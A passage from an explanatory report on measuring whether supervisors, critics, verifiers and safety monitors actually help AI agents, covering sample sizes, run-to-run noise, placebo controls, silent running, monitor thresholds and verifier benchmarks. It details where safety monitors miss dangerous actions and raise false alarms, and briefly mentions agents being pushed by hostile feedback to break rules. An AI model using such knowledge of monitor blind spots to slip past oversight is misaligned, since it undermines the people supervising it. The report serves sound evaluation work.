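| 15 | 12 to 3 | 18 points |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 20 points |
| 25 | 18 to 7 | 22 points |

With five or fewer changed tasks, no result can reach significance. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect the limits of their authorisation, publishes a similar table for its 45 scenarios. It also reports a "noise fraction", which reaches 0.5 when changes in the two directions cancel out.

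### The ALFWorld pilot

Vasudev and colleagues published the rates from their 50-task ALFWorld pilot with Qwen-3-8B, but not the counts. The following counts are reconstructed from those rates, assuming that each task was run three times, as in most of their other experiments.

With 150 runs, the base agent's 10.7% success rate corresponds to 16 successes and 134 failures. A 56% disruption rate means the supervisor turned 9 of those successes into failures, and a 12% recovery rate means it turned 16 of the failures into successes. The net gain is 7 runs out of 150, which matches the published 4.7 points.

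The pilot was weak evidence that the critic helped, although the failure rate of 89% looks comfortably higher than the break-even rate of 82%. In 25 flips, a fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 about 23% of the time. The evidence is even weaker if the critic tended to affect a given task the same way in every run, because three runs of one task then give less information than runs of three different tasks.

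Within the pilot's data, comparing the failure rate with the break-even rate is equivalent to checking whether recoveries outnumber disruptions, so it adds no further evidence. The comparison becomes a prediction when a developer applies the pilot's recovery rate r and disruption rate d to new tasks.

Vasudev and colleagues say that applying the rates from one kind of task to another is untested and probably unreliable. In one of their experiments, Qwen-3-8B wrote patches for software issues in a single attempt, without tools, and failed 90% of the time. Based on the ALFWorld rates, the critic should have raised success by about five percentage points. Instead, rollback lowered success from 10.0% to 7.8%, and warnings left it unchanged. With only 30 tasks, chance could explain the gap, but a model that can't gather new information also has little to help it recover from a mistake.

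### How many tasks a pilot needs

The required number of tasks depends on δ, the true change in the success rate, and ψ, the share of tasks whose outcome changes. A pilot has 80% power if it would detect the change four times out of five. For a two-sided test at p < 0.05, a standard formula gives:

N = (1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

| True change in success rate | Tasks whose outcome changes | Tasks needed |
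|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 35% | 42 |
| 10 points | 20% | about 155 |
| 5 points | 15% | about 470 |
| 3 points | 15% | about 1,300 |
| 3 points | 5% | about 430 |

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses a simpler formula, which gives 37 tasks for the first row and the same 1,300 for the 3-point change at 15%. In small pilots, the exact coin-toss test needs a few more tasks than either formula gives.

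A 50-task pilot can detect a collapse like MiniMax's on HotPotQA but will usually miss a gain like Qwen's on ALFWorld, so it is best used to rule out large losses. Even if the pilot shows no significant loss, the supervisor may still be lowering the agent's score by several points.

Running both versions on the same tasks greatly reduces the number needed. Across 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many tasks as a test that treats the two sets of results as unrelated. However, common sample-size calculators make it easy to overstate the saving. A developer needs 1,028 tasks to separate success rates of 65% and 60% when the two sets of results are moderately correlated, but three of the five tools Kotawala tried lead to an answer of 515 if the user applies the obvious correction for pairing.

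These numbers are also valid only if the tasks are independent. Fifty refund requests written from five templates contain less information than fifty unrelated ones. On the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, the data weren't enough to reliably separate the models in four of nine neighbouring pairs. When Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject, the count rose to six.

### Running the base agent twice

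Agents often get different results on the same task even when nothing has changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 coding agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when they set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word, to zero.

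In one pair of runs at zero temperature, the model produced the same first 93 tokens. In the first run, it then searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

An average score doesn't show most of this variation. One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on average. Over five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but 15.5% every time, so about 37% would have mixed results.

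Suppose every task has the same chance of success, q, and a developer adds a supervisor that does nothing. A task that failed in the run without the supervisor succeeds in the other run with probability q, so the apparent recovery rate r is q. A task that succeeded fails in the other run with probability 1 − q, so the apparent disruption rate d is 1 − q. The break-even failure rate is then:

d / (r + d) = (1 − q) / (q + 1 − q) = 1 − q

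Even a supervisor with no effect will appear to fix some tasks and break others, because the agent's results vary between runs. If an agent fails 60% of the time on its own, a test that runs 100 tasks with and without such a supervisor would show about 24 recoveries (tasks that succeed only with the supervisor) and 24 disruptions (tasks that succeed only without it). Real tasks vary in difficulty, which lowers both numbers, but they still balance on average.

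A developer should run the base agent twice without the supervisor and count the tasks whose outcomes change. If 20 outcomes change between those runs and about 20 change when the supervisor is added, most of the apparent recoveries (failures that became successes) and disruptions (successes that became failures) are probably noise. McNemar's test is still valid for the net change, because chance produces both kinds of change equally often. It can't identify which individual changes the supervisor caused, so someone who reads through the disrupted tasks may blame the supervisor for failures that happened by chance.

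Repeating the whole test reduces the noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent on the full benchmark, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures cover only randomness between runs on the same tasks, so a developer needs more tasks to find out whether a gain would hold on others.

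### Uptake, cost and a stopping rule

For each objection, testers should log whether the agent changed its work and whether the change helped. If they looked only at the success rate, they would miss a case like Tanveer's self-review, where the solver ignored most of the false alarms.

The cost of running a supervisor includes the extra work it causes the agent to do. Tanveer divides the added tokens by the added correct answers, which gives about 23,700 tokens per extra correct answer with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer and 25,600 with self-review. A developer can compare this with the cost of a second attempt or a better base model. Developers also need to measure delay separately. A critic that takes two seconds per step adds 30 seconds to a 15-step run, which matters if a customer is waiting but not if the job runs overnight.

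A developer who checks the results after every task and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 will often conclude that a useless supervisor works. Some tests allow for continuous checking, but in Kotawala's analysis using one roughly doubled the threshold a result had to pass. It is also safe to plan just two checks and require p < 0.025 at each.

The kettle shop could start with 50 simulated requests. If disruptions outnumber recoveries with p < 0.025, the shop drops the supervisor. Otherwise it continues to about 570 requests, enough to detect a 5-point gain at this stricter threshold if 15% of outcomes change. It switches the supervisor on only if recoveries outnumber disruptions with p < 0.025 and the gain is worth the added cost and delay.

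### Controls for the trigger and the message

A supervisor can raise success for reasons unrelated to its judgement, such as giving the agent more time or a second attempt. To test whether the timing of its interruptions matters, a developer can interrupt the agent at random moments, just as often as the supervisor does. On HotPotQA, random interruption did almost as well as Vasudev and colleagues' critic. When the team tried fixed rates, interrupting a random 20% of steps lowered Qwen's success from 57% to 48%, and interrupting 50% lowered it to 42%, so the interruptions themselves were harmful.

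*AEGIS* (2026), a study of a backup system for robots, uses two such controls. One calls the backup at random steps at the same rate as the real signal. The other calls it exactly as often, and at similar points in the run, but without using the signal. Every version starts from the same task, random seed and initial state. Before collecting data, the team also wrote down which result would refute its claim.

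The test also needs a placebo message, with the same format as the supervisor's message but no information in it. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), small coding models received feedback on what had happened when their programs ran. On 69 problems, this feedback led to a net gain of three over the baseline, but only one over the placebo (p = 0.50). A simpler control is to let the agent reconsider with no message at all, as Li and colleagues did.

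Randomising each decision within a run gives more detail than comparing whole runs. Sawarni and colleagues randomised whether each tool call was reviewed, then used one set of runs to estimate the effects of many review rules, such as reviewing only certain tools. This takes far fewer runs than a separate experiment for each rule. They also randomised hostile feedback after failed code submissions to measure whether it makes an agent more likely to break the rules. A supervisor that keeps rejecting an agent's work could have a similar effect.

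Starting the runs with and without the supervisor from the same state, saved just before the supervisor would act, removes differences that arise earlier in the run. If the share of cases in which the two outcomes differ then falls from 15% to 5%, detecting a 3-point gain takes about 430 cases instead of 1,300. Where a system can't save a running environment, the developer can often rebuild the state by replaying the recorded commands in a fresh one, as Luo and colleagues did to grade unfinished work. The rest of each run is still random, so the developer should run several copies from each state.

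### Silent running

In silent running, the supervisor judges real work, and the system logs its verdicts but does not act on them. The developer then compares the verdicts with the outcomes to measure the false alarm rate, the miss rate, and the calibration of any probabilities. The developer can also measure the supervisor's own cost. This is the best time to measure false alarms, because once a supervisor blocks or changes work, the developer no longer sees how that work would have turned out.

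Reviewers should grade a sample of passed work as well as flagged work, or they won't find the faults the supervisor missed. They should also grade before they see the supervisor's verdict. In the Microsoft study of computer-use verifiers, annotators changed 16.6% of their judgements after reading the verifier's reasoning. Nearly all of these changes were from success to failure, often because the verifier had found a real fault.

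Silent running can't measure the recovery rate, the disruption rate or uptake, because the agent never receives an objection. It also can't show how one intervention leads to another, as happened on HotPotQA. The critic's AUROC of 0.94 came from recorded runs, which contained no chains of interventions.

Running a safety monitor silently leaves the agent unprotected, so the developer should keep the existing safeguards on or test in a copy of the system where dangerous actions have no real effect. After launch, the developer can keep the estimate of false alarms up to date by letting a small random share of flagged but harmless-looking actions run in such a copy.

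### Setting a monitor's threshold

Suppose a monitor estimates the probability π that an action is dangerous. Blocking a harmless action costs A, and letting a dangerous one through costs M. Blocking is worthwhile when π × M exceeds (1 − π) × A, which means:

π > A / (A + M)

If a wrongly paid refund costs the shop $40 and holding a valid one costs $5, the monitor should hold any refund with more than an 11% risk of being wrong. If the risk is instead a data leak that would cost $10,000, the threshold falls to 0.05%.

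The rule assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated and that an alarm prevents the harm, but an alarm that only asks a person for approval may not prevent it. If staff stopped only about 14% of wrong refunds, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, each justified alarm would save just $5.44 on average. The threshold would rise to 48%, and the shop would do better to fix the approval process.

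When a monitor gives only yes-or-no verdicts, a developer can compare settings by the total harm expected from misses and false alarms. This depends on how common dangerous actions are as well as on how harmful each error is. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, removing the second stage of Claude Code's classifier would be worthwhile only if a miss did more than about 780 times as much harm as a false alarm. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a miss would have to do more than about 7,800 times as much harm.

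The developer also has to choose whether to count errors per action or per run. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts an unsafe run as caught if the monitor raises an alarm at any step. By this measure, if runs last 100 steps, a monitor that flags 1% of steps at random catches 63% of unsafe runs and raises a false alarm on 63% of safe ones. An alarm raised after the damage also counts as a catch, so the test should record whether the alarm came before the harmful action.

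### Rare dangers and new models

Ordinary work contains too few dangerous actions to measure a monitor's miss rate. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a log of 10,000 actions contains about ten. Even if the monitor catches all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, the monitor would have to catch 59 out of 59 dangerous actions, and someone would have to find those 59 among about 59,000 logged actions.

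Developers have to construct dangerous cases and measure false alarms separately on ordinary work. The dangerous cases should include pairs that differ only in the fact that makes one action unauthorised, such as who owns a file. If every dangerous case is a command to wipe the disk, the monitor will seem to work better than it does. The cases should also include errors that agents have actually made, since GPT-4 judged random arithmetic expressions far more accurately than expressions it had generated itself.

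A test collection usually contains a larger share of dangerous runs than real work does, so a supervisor's precision will look higher in testing than it is in real work. According to *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream safety monitors were raised on safe runs. That share would probably be higher in everyday use.

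Developers have to repeat the test when the base model changes, because the new model may fail less often, make errors that are harder to detect, or respond differently to interruptions. Retesting takes less work if they keep a fixed set of tasks and constructed cases, but they have to run the new agent on them, because they can't learn how it responds to objections from recorded runs of the old one.

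### Benchmarks that grade verifiers

Several benchmarks from 2026 can help a developer choose a verifier to test. Most grade verdicts on recorded runs, so they share the limits of silent running.

CUAVerifierBench, which Microsoft researchers released with *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, contains 246 web runs by one small agent. People labelled whether the agent achieved the user's goal and, separately, whether it acted well. The two labels can differ because a login page can stop an agent that made no mistakes. In-house experts labelled 140 of the runs and outside annotators labelled 106. The table shows, in percent, how well three verifiers judged whether the agent achieved the goal.

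| Verifier and model | Misses, in-house | False alarms, in-house | Misses, outside | False alarms, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10 | 44 | 28 | 18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22 | 33 | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7 | 57 | 26 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 31 |

Giving the older verifiers a stronger model reduced their misses but increased their false alarms, so changing the supervisor's model also calls for a new test. The Universal Verifier's 8% miss rate on the outside set is a better estimate than the near-zero rate its paper describes, because the developers tuned the verifier on the in-house set. The verifier also rejected almost a third of the successful runs. The published rates imply that only about 17 of the outside runs succeeded, so the false alarm rates in the last column are very rough.

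*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much verifiers improve when they can inspect the environment. The benchmark has 516 labelled runs on 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the team rebuilt the final state of each run so that the verifier could open the files or query the database. With tools, the F1 score of GPT-5-mini rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. More rounds of inspection also helped, but more reasoning did not reliably help.

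A verifier that always answers "success" would have an F1 score of about 67 on this benchmark if half the runs are successes, as the design of the office tasks suggests. Several leading models without tools scored below that overall, including GPT-5 at 61.0. The results only partly support Shi and colleagues' claim that weaker models with tools consistently beat the best models without them. DeepSeek-V3.2 did, but GPT-5-mini with tools scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro without them (75.1).

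Unlike most benchmarks, *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) also tests whether better verdicts lead to a better choice among several attempts. It contains 681 runs, of which 203 form the test set. The test runs come from only 14 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 203 independent runs would.

*ATBench* (2026) tests safety monitors on recorded runs. General models and specialised guard models review the same runs, judge whether each was safe, and classify the risk. Because the runs are already complete, this measures how well a monitor recognises danger afterwards, which is easier than stopping an action in time.

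If a verifier can decline to judge, the developer should count its abstentions separately in a pilot and include the cost of having a person judge those runs. On OSWorld, *VeriCUA* gave a verdict on 78% of runs and was right in 88.7% of those cases. Its accuracy fell to 79.5% when abstentions were counted as rejections.
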